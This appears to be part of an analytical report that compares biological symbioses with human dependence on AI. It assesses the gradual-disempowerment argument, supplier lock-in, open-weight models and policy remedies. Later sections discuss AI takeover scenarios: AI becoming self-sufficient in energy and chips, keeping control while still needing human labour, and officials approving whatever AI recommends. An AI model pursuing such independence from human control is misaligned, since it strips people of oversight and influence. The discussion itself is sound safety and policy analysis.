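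The Hydnophytinae, a group of tropical plants, some of which house ants in hollow chambers, fit the first prediction. Chomicki and Renner (2017), in *Partner abundance controls mutualism stability and the pace of morphological change*, found that plants in this group had lost their partnership with ants 12 times. All 12 losses seem to have occurred in generalists, which do not rely on particular ants, and they occurred at high altitudes, where ants were scarce. Specialists may have kept the partnership because it served them better, but specialists that lost their ants may also have died out, leaving no trace in the family tree.

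A partnership that lasts need not benefit both sides. *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts* (Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova, 2026) models hosts and symbionts that cannot live apart. Symbionts inside a host compete, which favours those that take more from it. The host evolves to take more from them in return, and often ends up no better off than before the two began to adapt to each other. Strict inheritance reduces the competition and can align the partners' interests, but in a small enough host population the symbionts still evolve to exploit the host. Similarly, permanent dependence on AI would not by itself show that people are better off with it.

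### The cases side by side

Six conditions recur in the cases from biology and history. The table gives them for the dependent partner. "Unknown" often means that biologists have never found a lineage that left the partnership.

| Who depends on what | Does the lost capacity survive? | Does the partner come automatically? | Is the need constant? | Is there a substitute? | Have numbers outgrown the old way? | Do those who leave lose out? | Outcome |
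|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitochondria on their host cells | Partly, in the host's nucleus | Yes | Yes | None known | No | Unknown | No return known |
| Complex cells on mitochondria | In some bacteria | Yes | Yes | Genes from bacteria | No | Unknown | One group escaped |
| Sap-feeding insects on bacteria | In other microbes | Yes | Yes | New microbes, rarely a new diet | No | Unknown | Many changed partner, few ended the need |
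| Farming ants on fungus | Only in other ants | Yes | Yes | Only other fungi | In leaf-cutters | Probably | No return known |
| Jeon's amoebae on bacteria | Unclear | Yes | Yes | None found | No | They die | No recovery |
| *Asobara tabida* wasps on *Wolbachia* | In related wasps | Yes | Yes | None found | No | Most are sterile | No recovery |
| Seed plants on root fungi | Unclear | No | Depends on soil | Other partners, cluster roots, prey | No | Mainly without a substitute | About 25 complete losses |
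| Nodule-forming plants on bacteria | Yes, roots still absorb nitrogen | No | Depends on soil | Nitrogen in soil | No | Not in rich soil | At least eight losses |
| *Amanita* fungi on living plants | In free-living relatives | No | Yes | None found | No | Unknown | No return known |
| *Leptopilina* wasps on their hosts' fat | Yes, switched off | Yes | Depends on host | Making their own | No | Not in lean hosts | Capacity still works |
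| Tyrosine-dependent *E. coli* on a partner | Possibly in the partner | Yes | Yes | Possibly another gene | No | No, they did better | Recovery within 45 days |
| People on farming | In a few groups | Yes | Yes | Wild food for a few | Yes | Usually | Only small groups left |
| Sailors on modern instruments | In a few teachers | Yes | No | Stars and swells | No | Not on these voyages | Skill revived |

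Wherever a dependence ended, the organism or community had a substitute or could still acquire a working version of the lost capacity. A version that survives elsewhere helps only if the dependent organism or community can acquire it. Farming ants cannot learn to hunt from the ants that still do, but Hawaiians could learn navigation from a Micronesian.

Getting a partner automatically matters less for reversibility than the removal experiments might suggest. Sap-feeding insects inherit their bacteria but have replaced them many times. *Amanita* fungi have to find a plant in each generation, yet none is known to have returned to living alone. Inheritance may make losing a partner more harmful without making the partner harder to replace.

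Growth in numbers is a separate obstacle to reversal, and it remains even if the old skills are kept. The table can't show how much each condition matters, because thirteen well-known cases are too few and several of the conditions tend to occur together.

### Applying the conditions to AI

Most of the skills that AI is taking over survive in people who learned them without it, but those people will retire. Suppose members of a profession work for 40 years, their ages are evenly spread, and every newcomer from 2026 learns only with AI. Half of those who trained without it will have retired by 2046 and the last by 2066. Employment has also fallen among young Americans in occupations exposed to AI. If this continues, there would be fewer people to learn from those who trained without it.

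AI does some work that people never could. A company might use it to read a million customer messages a week, which its staff could never have done. Sap-feeding insects are in a similar position, since their ancestors could not make the amino acids missing from sap either. If the company lost AI, it would have to find another supplier or do without the service.

AI increasingly reaches people who did not choose to use it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that nearly 53% of the population adopted generative AI within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. A child who has AI before learning to write an essay may never find out how well they could write alone. Such exposure makes dependence more likely, but the biological cases suggest that it isn't enough to make dependence permanent.

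Occasional use can keep a capacity alive, as it did in the simulated *Leptopilina* wasps. People get occasional practice working without AI when a service fails, an exam forbids it or an employer bans it from confidential work. These interruptions will probably become rarer as AI gets cheaper and more reliable. Skills that people need only in emergencies are especially at risk because ordinary work does not reveal their loss, much as a defensive symbiont can seem useless until an enemy arrives.

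The amount of work could also outgrow the people available to do it. If everyone keeps their skills, the share of the work that staff can do without AI is

N × r / W

In a hypothetical office of 100 people, each person can handle 20 cases a day without AI, or 2,000 in total. With AI, each can handle 50. If the workload grows to 5,000 cases a day and the AI then fails, the staff can do only 40% of the work. The result is the same if the workload stays at 2,000 and the employer cuts the staff to 40 before the AI fails. Retraining would not help in either situation, because the office would have too few people.

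There is little direct evidence of how dependent people have become on AI. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that the volume of text handled by the company's AI Gateway, which passes requests from applications to AI models, grew by 29% in June 2026. That shows how fast AI can take on more work, but people may not need all of the output.

Whether people who give up AI would fall behind depends on how much it helps them. METR's first experiment and the Danish earnings data suggest that people would have lost little by giving it up in 2024 and early 2025. AI has improved greatly since then, and more programmers refuse to work without it, so the disadvantage of giving it up is probably growing, except where rules protect unaided work, as in chess tournaments.

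Dependence could reverse when a partner becomes harder to keep. The tyrosine-dependent bacteria recovered while antibiotics were harming the partner they relied on, and the ant-plants lost their partnership where ants were scarce. *Anthropic passes OpenAI in business adoption*, a news digest from May 2026, reports that Uber had already spent its AI budget for the year on Anthropic's Claude. But a high bill may only lead a company to look for a cheaper model. *Mutualisms in a changing world* (2010) lists three ways for a mutualism to break down: the partners become antagonists, one of them switches to a new partner, or one abandons the partnership. Of these, only the third would end dependence on AI.

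### Depending on one supplier

Dependence on one AI supplier is how much worse people do when that supplier disappears and the others remain, while dependence on AI in general is how much worse they do when all of it disappears. The first can fall while the second rises, because an organisation that can easily switch models has less reason to keep people who can work without AI.

Dependence on AI in general seems to be growing. Stanford HAI reports that 88% of organisations use AI and that the leading models are now nearly indistinguishable, which should make any one of them easier to replace. Messer (2026), in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, reports that the share of large companies using three or more families of models rose from 68% to 81%. The market leader can also change quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic led an index by the company Ramp for the first time, with 34.4%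 of the businesses in it paying for Anthropic's models and 32.3% paying for OpenAI's. OpenAI's share had barely changed over the year, so many of Anthropic's new customers were probably adding a supplier or buying AI for the first time.

Switching still takes work. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, describes an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of the respondents, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system during the past year while keeping the rest of the application. Their experience varied:

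| Result of replacing the model | Share of those who replaced one |
|---|---|
| Took almost no effort | 13% |
| Took a few weeks or more of extra engineering | 70% |
| Took more than a month | 36% |
| New model did as well or better | 55% |
| Performance fell and the application needed rework, or the company went back | 45% |

Engineers write instructions, tools and tests to suit the model they start with, and a replacement may behave differently. Some companies also fine-tune a model, training it further on their own examples, and they have to repeat this for each new model. This is partly why PayPal decided to fine-tune less.

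Biologists have found a similar obstacle to changing partners. In *Post‐association barrier to host switching maintained despite strong selection*, Dinges, Lively and Bashey‐Visser conclude from work on bacterial symbionts that dependence is hardest to transfer when an organism accepts only a few types of partner. Companies have an advantage because their engineers can deliberately redesign the connection.

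By the definition used here, dependence on a single model is usually reversible within weeks or months. The survey may make switching look easier than it is, because companies that expected serious trouble may never have tried. It also doesn't cover sudden withdrawals, only replacements that companies chose to make, usually with time to prepare.

A problem that affected several suppliers at once would be much harder to escape. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) states that three providers handle about 88% of the requests that US companies' working applications send to AI models. Its author works for a developer of open-weight models, which has an interest in stressing this risk. Still, a backup supplier helps little if the same law, cyberattack or shortage of computing power stops both suppliers.

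### What open-weight models preserve

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with suitable computers can download and run a copy, which the developer cannot remotely withdraw. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) reports that a large open-weight model from Meta runs on just two desktop computers.

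Estimates of how much people use open-weight models depend on the measure. These models produced 11% of the text passing through Vercel's gateway in April 2026 and 29% in June, but accounted for less than 4% of spending. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports a peak of 62% on 22 August. In science, *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found them in 44% of this year's papers that used a single family of language models and in 87% of those that used several.

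Few businesses, however, pay for services that run open-weight models. Fortune (2026) reports, from Ramp's data, that 6.1% of businesses that spent money on AI paid for these services in July, up from 4.5% in January. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) describes the models as far from the norm in large companies, many of which are still experimenting. Because open-weight models are cheap, a few heavy users can produce a great deal of text with them. Most companies have a possible substitute in these models but have not yet tested it on their own work.

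Having a model's weights does not guarantee a working service. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model close to the best available, demand exceeded the company's computing capacity and it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers. Many users rent open-weight models from hosting companies instead of running the models themselves. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that the same model can differ between hosts in speed, reliability and the tasks it can handle. It also found that people keep using older versions after newer ones appear, so a replacement does not have to be the latest model.

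Users can keep a model they have downloaded, but they generally cannot rebuild it. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. So users still rely on developers for improved models.

Open weights protect access to AI, but they don't preserve human skill. By making AI cheaper and harder to take away, they could even lead people to practise without it less often.

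### What policy can change

Governments, employers and schools can influence all six conditions, though some much more easily than others:

| Condition | Possible measure | What it would preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving skill | Pay for training posts in which beginners do the work themselves | People who can do the work and teach it |
| Automatic supply | Teach basic skills before giving students AI that supplies answers | The chance to learn the skill in the first place |
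| Constant use | Schedule regular work and emergency drills without AI | Practised skill, and a measure of what staff can still do |
| Substitutes | Test a second supplier and keep a working open-weight model | Access to AI, but no human skill |
| Outgrown numbers | Keep enough staff to run essential services without AI | The ability to do the most urgent work |
| Competition | Apply the same training and staffing rules to all competitors | A reason to keep people who can work without AI |

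Substitutes are the easiest to secure, because a company can test a second model without coordinating with its competitors. Governments can help by requiring suppliers to let customers take their data and settings elsewhere. They can also reduce the number of substitutes. Mozilla reports that in 2026 US policymakers debated and decided against a ban on open-weight models, which would have removed one of the main alternatives to the large suppliers.

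Preserving skill takes longer and reduces output every year. Airlines accept this loss for their pilots, but it is unclear how much practice other professions need. In simulations by Park and colleagues, people who had to do a fifth of their tasks alone still lost most of their capability. Employers would do better to measure unaided performance regularly and increase practice when it falls than to rely on a fixed percentage of unaided work. Written records and recordings are cheap to add, but they preserve only the part of a skill that people can explain.

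Staffing rules would have to be based on how much work cannot wait. In the office with 5,000 cases a day, 100 people could handle 2,000 without AI. If no more than 2,000 are urgent, the office can get through an interruption with its present staff, provided they have kept their skills. If 3,000 are urgent, it needs 50 more people, who may have little to do while the AI works. A hospital might accept that expense for emergency care but is unlikely to accept it for every service.

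Competition is the hardest condition to change. A government can require every hospital in the country to train doctors to work without AI, so no hospital loses patients to a cheaper rival that skips the training. It cannot give the same protection to firms that compete with foreign companies unless other governments adopt similar rules or it pays for the skills itself.

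## How far the biology supports the gradual disempowerment argument

Training posts and staffing rules can keep people able to work without AI, but they do not give anyone a reason to need those people. The gradual disempowerment argument is mostly about that reason. Biology bears on some of its six steps much more than on others:

| Step of the argument | Closest evidence from biology | Verdict |
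|---|---|---|
| 1. Economies and governments serve people fairly well, but not by nature | None | A question for history and politics |
| 2. They do so partly because they need people | Hosts keep the partners they need, but often control them | Partly supported |
| 3. If AI replaces people, these systems may drift away from what people want | Insects lost old symbionts after gaining substitutes | Supported, if AI can replace people completely |
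| 4. AI may pursue harmful rewards more effectively than people have | Bacteria that multiply faster but feed their host less can spread within it | Weakly supported |
| 5. Trouble spreads from one system to another | No close parallel | Untested |
| 6. People permanently lose their influence | Replaced symbionts that could not live alone died out, but many other dependences ended | Possible, but not established |

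Even some who accept the argument doubt its first step. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks present institutions often serve people badly and can keep doing so because there is so much wealth to spare.

### Could lost skills make disempowerment permanent?

Suppose a government has let AI run its tax system for 30 years, and voters then want people to take over again. Most of the officials who once did the work have retired. The government finds 50 who still remember it and pays them to teach. If each expert, including the newly trained ones, can train three others every five years, there will be about 3,200 experts after 15 years. Taxpayers would put up with slow and faulty work in the meantime, but the loss would not be permanent.

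Biology supports the idea that people could lose the ability to do work they hand over to AI. It gives weaker support to the idea that their dependence on AI would be permanent, because many organisms stopped depending on a partner once they had a substitute or regained what they had lost.

The government in this example still had the power to order the retraining. Losing skills would do more lasting harm if it also stopped people from noticing that something was wrong. An official who cannot follow a tax calculation cannot tell whether the AI has made a mistake or has begun to favour one group over another.

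People could also keep every skill and still lose influence. A translator who is as good as ever has little bargaining power if the employer can get the same translation from AI for a few cents. Loss of skill can delay a recovery of influence by decades, but something else would have to prevent that recovery permanently, such as people losing the power to insist on being taught.

### From delegation to lost capacity

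*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) gives lost capacity a much larger role. In its proposed chain of causes, AI systems that select what officials see favour vivid crises over slow dangers. As institutions rush from one crisis to the next, human deliberation comes to look too slow, so they delegate more decisions to AI. Officials then get less practice at making decisions, and specialists in prevention leave. People still vote, but eventually nobody has the expertise or standing to challenge what the AI decides.

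Sahoo expresses the loss of capacity as

C(next year) = C × (1 − δD − α)

C is an institution's capacity to question and change AI's recommendations, and D is the share of decisions it delegates. Delegation erodes capacity at rate δ, and α is a further loss that applies only when the capacity goes unused. Sahoo's main estimates are 8% a year for δ and 9% for α. An institution that delegated everything would lose 17% of its remaining capacity each year and have about 3.5% left after 18 years, roughly when Sahoo expects the loss to become irreversible.

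This equation leaves out hiring and training, so capacity can never rise. If an institution stops delegating and puts its staff back to work, capacity stops falling but never recovers. Even an institution that always delegated just a tenth of its decisions would lose half its capacity in about 86 years and nearly all of it eventually. Irreversibility is therefore an assumption of the model, not a result. Sahoo reports that capacity reaches the point of no return for every set of rates tested, after 8 to 50 years, but this is to be expected when capacity can only fall. The paper also reports that a full package of reforms makes capacity recover, which this equation cannot produce.

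Adding training changes the result. Suppose an institution keeps using its capacity, and each year training restores a fraction r of what is missing. Capacity then settles at

r / (r + δD)

If the institution delegates half its decisions, it keeps about 56% of its capacity when r is 5% and 20% when r is 1%. The outcome depends on how much the institution chooses to train.

Sahoo gives a reason to expect institutions to choose badly. Once capacity is low enough, rebuilding it takes a large investment that must compete with the latest crisis and with AI that already does the work. This is plausible and resembles what Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment, but it is a claim about incentives and needs its own evidence.

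The evidence in the paper is thin. Sahoo calculates that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and did not recover after the financial crisis. Most of those years came before capable AI, and a budget does not measure whether officials can challenge a decision. The paper also puts prevention at 86% of all federal spending in 2007, which cannot be right because total spending was in the trillions. Sahoo acknowledges that one country's budget is not enough evidence and that the estimated rates are very uncertain.

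As one remedy, Sahoo proposes that institutions reserve some important decisions for human deliberation, partly because the ability to deliberate fades without use. This makes sense even if the model is wrong, and airlines have pilots practise flying by hand for much the same reason.

### What happens to a partner that nobody needs

Rainey compares people to mitochondria, but a cell needs its mitochondria and AI may not always need people. The symbionts that insects replaced are a closer parallel.

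Cicadas could not live without *Hodgkinia* until a fungus supplied the same nutrients. After that, a cicada that failed to pass *Hodgkinia* to its eggs probably lost little or nothing, so families without it could spread. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a similar process, which could happen without hostility if institutions no longer lost anything by neglecting people.

A discarded partner's fate depended on whether it could live elsewhere. The replaced lineages of *Hodgkinia*, which could not live outside a cicada, almost certainly died out. When pines abandoned their original root fungi, the fungi could still live on most other land plants. The fungi grown by the first fungus-farming ants could probably have survived without ants.

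People would therefore be in most danger if institutions stopped needing them after they had lost the ability to support themselves. Practical skills would help people survive as well as bargain, since a community that could feed itself, repair its own equipment and treat its own sick would cope better if an automated economy left it out. But it would still need land and energy, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI-run businesses might outbid people for both.

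A partner can also survive in a smaller role. Some strains of *Vidania*, a bacterium that lives in planthoppers, now help make one amino acid instead of seven. People might similarly keep a few jobs that AI cannot do or that the law reserves for them.

These cases support the argument's third step only if the substitute can do everything essential that the old partner did. They cannot show whether AI will reach that point. Symbionts were also protected only by their usefulness, whereas people have votes, property and courts, which they could use to exert control before their usefulness runs out.

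### What AI still needs from people

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR proposed in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that a population of AI systems would be self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human had died. The systems would have to run power stations, repair their buildings and robots, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and make chips from them. Cotra wrote that AI clearly lacked these abilities at the time.

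At present people supply at least five things that AI cannot do without:

| Need | What people provide | What could end the need |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Building and repairing power stations and lines | Robots that can do the same |
| Chips | Running the factories, often with unwritten knowledge of particular machines | AI that learns this work from data or by trial and error |
| Maintenance | Repairs, mining and cable work in awkward places | Cheap, durable robots with good hands |
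| Money | Customers, investors and taxpayers | Trade among automated businesses |
| Legal permission | Laws, building permits and export licences | Officials who approve whatever AI recommends |

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disagree about how long AI will depend on humans for its physical needs. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His middle estimate is 50 years, with a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

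Part of the disagreement is about robots. Lee points out that the human hand has a fine sense of touch and heals when cut, while a robot that breaks down every week is too expensive to use. Lee also wrote about delivery robots that seemed about to spread everywhere, but six years later they still had not. Cotra thinks software has held robots back more than their bodies have, and AI is improving that software.

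Lee and Cotra also disagree about unwritten knowledge. Lee argues that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know the quirks of specific machines. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this work, since a shortage of chips limits their growth. The incentive to automate could be very large either way. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates from US industry data that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

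AI can need some people without needing most of them. Cotra asks whether a thousand unskilled workers, wearing cameras and taking instructions from AI through earpieces, could do the physical work that robots could not. Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because mines, forests and cables are spread worldwide. Even 50 million people would be about 0.6% of the world's population. Everyone else would depend on those workers to bargain on their behalf.

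A particular institution could stop needing people long before AI becomes self-sufficient. A bank can replace its clerks with AI while human workers still make the chips it uses, and those workers' bargaining power does not help the clerks. The argument's third step therefore does not require self-sufficient AI.

Legal permission, by contrast, does not depend on anyone's skill or strength. The US government showed in June 2026 that it could force Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models. But permission protects people only if officials act for them and can enforce a refusal. In another post, Ajeya Cotra describes a later stage in which every country relies entirely on an automated military. Governments might then keep the legal right to refuse AI but be unable to enforce it.

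### Would mutual dependence protect people?

If AI needs people and people need AI, each loses when the other is harmed. On this view, deeper mutual dependence is a safeguard, and people should want AI to keep needing them. Figs and their wasps have a similar security.

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) models a version of the idea mathematically, inspired partly by ecology. In simulations, people and AI reached a stable and beneficial partnership with almost no domination when institutions regulated the relationship. Too little or too much regulation could lead to domination, a partnership that people could not leave although it benefited them little, or limits on how either side could develop. These results follow from the model's assumptions and do not predict what real institutions will do. But even in this favourable model, mutual dependence does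 not protect people without suitable rules.

Biology also gives reason to doubt that depending on a partner means losing control of it. Nearly all complex cells need their mitochondria, but most of the genes that mitochondria need are in the nucleus. Ants that farm domesticated fungus cannot live without it, but they control where it grows and carry it to new nests. Mutual dependence also did not prevent exploitation in the model of codependent partners by Lynch and colleagues, where hosts and symbionts that could not live apart still evolved to exploit each other.

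Cattle are a useful test because farmers need them. That need has made cattle one of the most numerous large animals on Earth, but they have no say in how they live. Kulveit and colleagues' comparison of disempowered people to cattle on an industrial farm therefore also shows that a group can be useful without having influence. Mowshowitz notes that dictators have similarly had to keep people alive and able to work and fight, but could otherwise do much as they liked.

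Workers with earpieces would be in a similar position. Unlike mitochondria, people could refuse such an arrangement, and Lee hopes they would. Being needed gives workers influence when they can withhold their work together and nobody can easily force or replace them. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could keep control of the world while still depending on people for important physical tasks.

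Mutual dependence would probably keep at least some people alive for as long as it lasted, but it would protect their influence only if they could still refuse to provide what AI needed. Making AI need people artificially, such as by requiring human approval for certain actions, could help if those people were free to say no. Mowshowitz expects that people who do not understand a decision, and who would lose their jobs for slowing it down, will simply approve it.

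### Would people resist?

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios leave out most of how people would respond. The scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse, such as rich companies buying friendlier laws, but little that would slow or reverse the process, and people in them passively lose control of their institutions.

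They would probably react, as workers have before. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička adds that AI now threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers. The outcome is also unlikely to be the same everywhere, because the European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government controls companies more tightly.

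Predictions can also affect whether they come true. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Jedlička thinks a widespread belief that AI will take over could instead provoke people to stop it. The "social singularity" is the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect AI's development, perhaps before the technology reaches any dramatic threshold.

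Some people are already resisting AI. Jedlička cites hunger strikes against developing advanced AI and attempts to sabotage models by poisoning their training data, but accepts that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. Many American communities have also opposed new data centres. This is the kind of corrective feedback that Jedlička describes, because the growth of AI provokes efforts to limit the land and power available to it.

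Opposition to data centres is weaker evidence that people will defend their influence over institutions. People may oppose a data centre because of its effect on their electricity bills or water supply and still let AI make decisions at work. A company that loses one site can also build elsewhere. Local opposition would be a more serious check if construction slowed across the country instead of moving.

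People also organise to keep AI. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) studied users' campaign for OpenAI to keep its GPT-4o model. Some relied on the model for work and others valued it as a companion. The researchers proposed that losing the choice of model turned users' complaints into demands for rights, and found some initial support. The users resisted a powerful company in order to keep depending on its product. Jedlička expects conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods or relationships depend on AI, and people it has harmed.

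Corrective feedback can preserve dependence in biology too. As the symbiotic bacterium *Hodgkinia* split into more lineages, periodical cicadas put more of its cells into each egg. This kept the cicadas alive, but it also kept them dependent on an increasingly burdensome symbiont.

Kulveit and colleagues address why people would not notice and stop the process. Part of their answer is that a remedy that works in one area can reduce people's influence in another. If the state taxed AI companies to support the unemployed, for example, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. If it regulated AI-made news and entertainment to protect people from manipulation, it would gain more power over what they read and watch.

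Mowshowitz replies that strikes, votes and rebellions have force partly because the people behind them might stop working, and that institutions need their work now but won't later. He also thinks stopping people from using AI would be harder than stopping companies from developing it, because every user who broke an agreement not to use it would gain an advantage.

Jedlička concedes several of these points. Past societies often corrected themselves, but that does not guarantee that ours will. Gradual disempowerment could also continue for a long time before unrest broke out, and a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. 19th-century machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect.

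The objection is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth or happen everywhere in the same way. It does not show that resistance would succeed after people had lost their economic value, because employers and governments still needed most people's work in the labour conflicts that Jedlička cites. Resistance is therefore likely to achieve most while AI still needs workers, land and permits. A law passed in that period to reserve decisions for people might last longer than a pay rise, which disappears with the job, if people can still enforce the law.

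### Where the analogy fails

Unlike natural selection, people can prepare for the future. A government can train teachers before the last experts retire or test whether a hospital can work without AI. Such foresight makes lasting dependence less likely if people act on it. But it can also speed up the loss of skills through anticipatory disinvestment, when people stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace.

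Unlike *Buchnera*, which nobody designed, AI has developers who can build in human approval, make a system easy to shut down and let users move to a competitor. Whether they do depends on what their customers and governments demand. Companies also design AI to be cheap, easy to copy and able to do as much human work as possible, so design could speed up people's replacement as easily as prevent it.

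AI also tends to improve, while many inherited symbionts decay. *Hodgkinia*'s decline may have given fungi the chance to replace it. As AI gets better, people who rely on it will probably feel less pressure to look for an alternative, which makes their dependence harder to end. Better AI could teach people the skills they have lost, but they would still need a reason to learn them.

Dependence on AI would develop much faster than obligate mutualism does, which makes people's need for AI easier to reverse but the loss of their influence harder to prevent. A few decades of using AI will hardly change human genes, so people could still relearn what they had lost. But legislatures and courts may have only a few years to respond to AI, whereas cicadas and aphids had millions of years to adapt to their partners.

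Finally, companies and governments differ from organisms. A cicada has an interest in surviving whether or not *Hodgkinia* benefits. An institution acts through its owners, officials and rules, and people can change its purpose even if they no longer do its work. This is a strong reason to doubt that replacing workers must end human influence. It is weaker if, as Mowshowitz expects, owners let AI make their decisions to keep up with competitors, because people would then have to take back control before they could change the institution's purpose.
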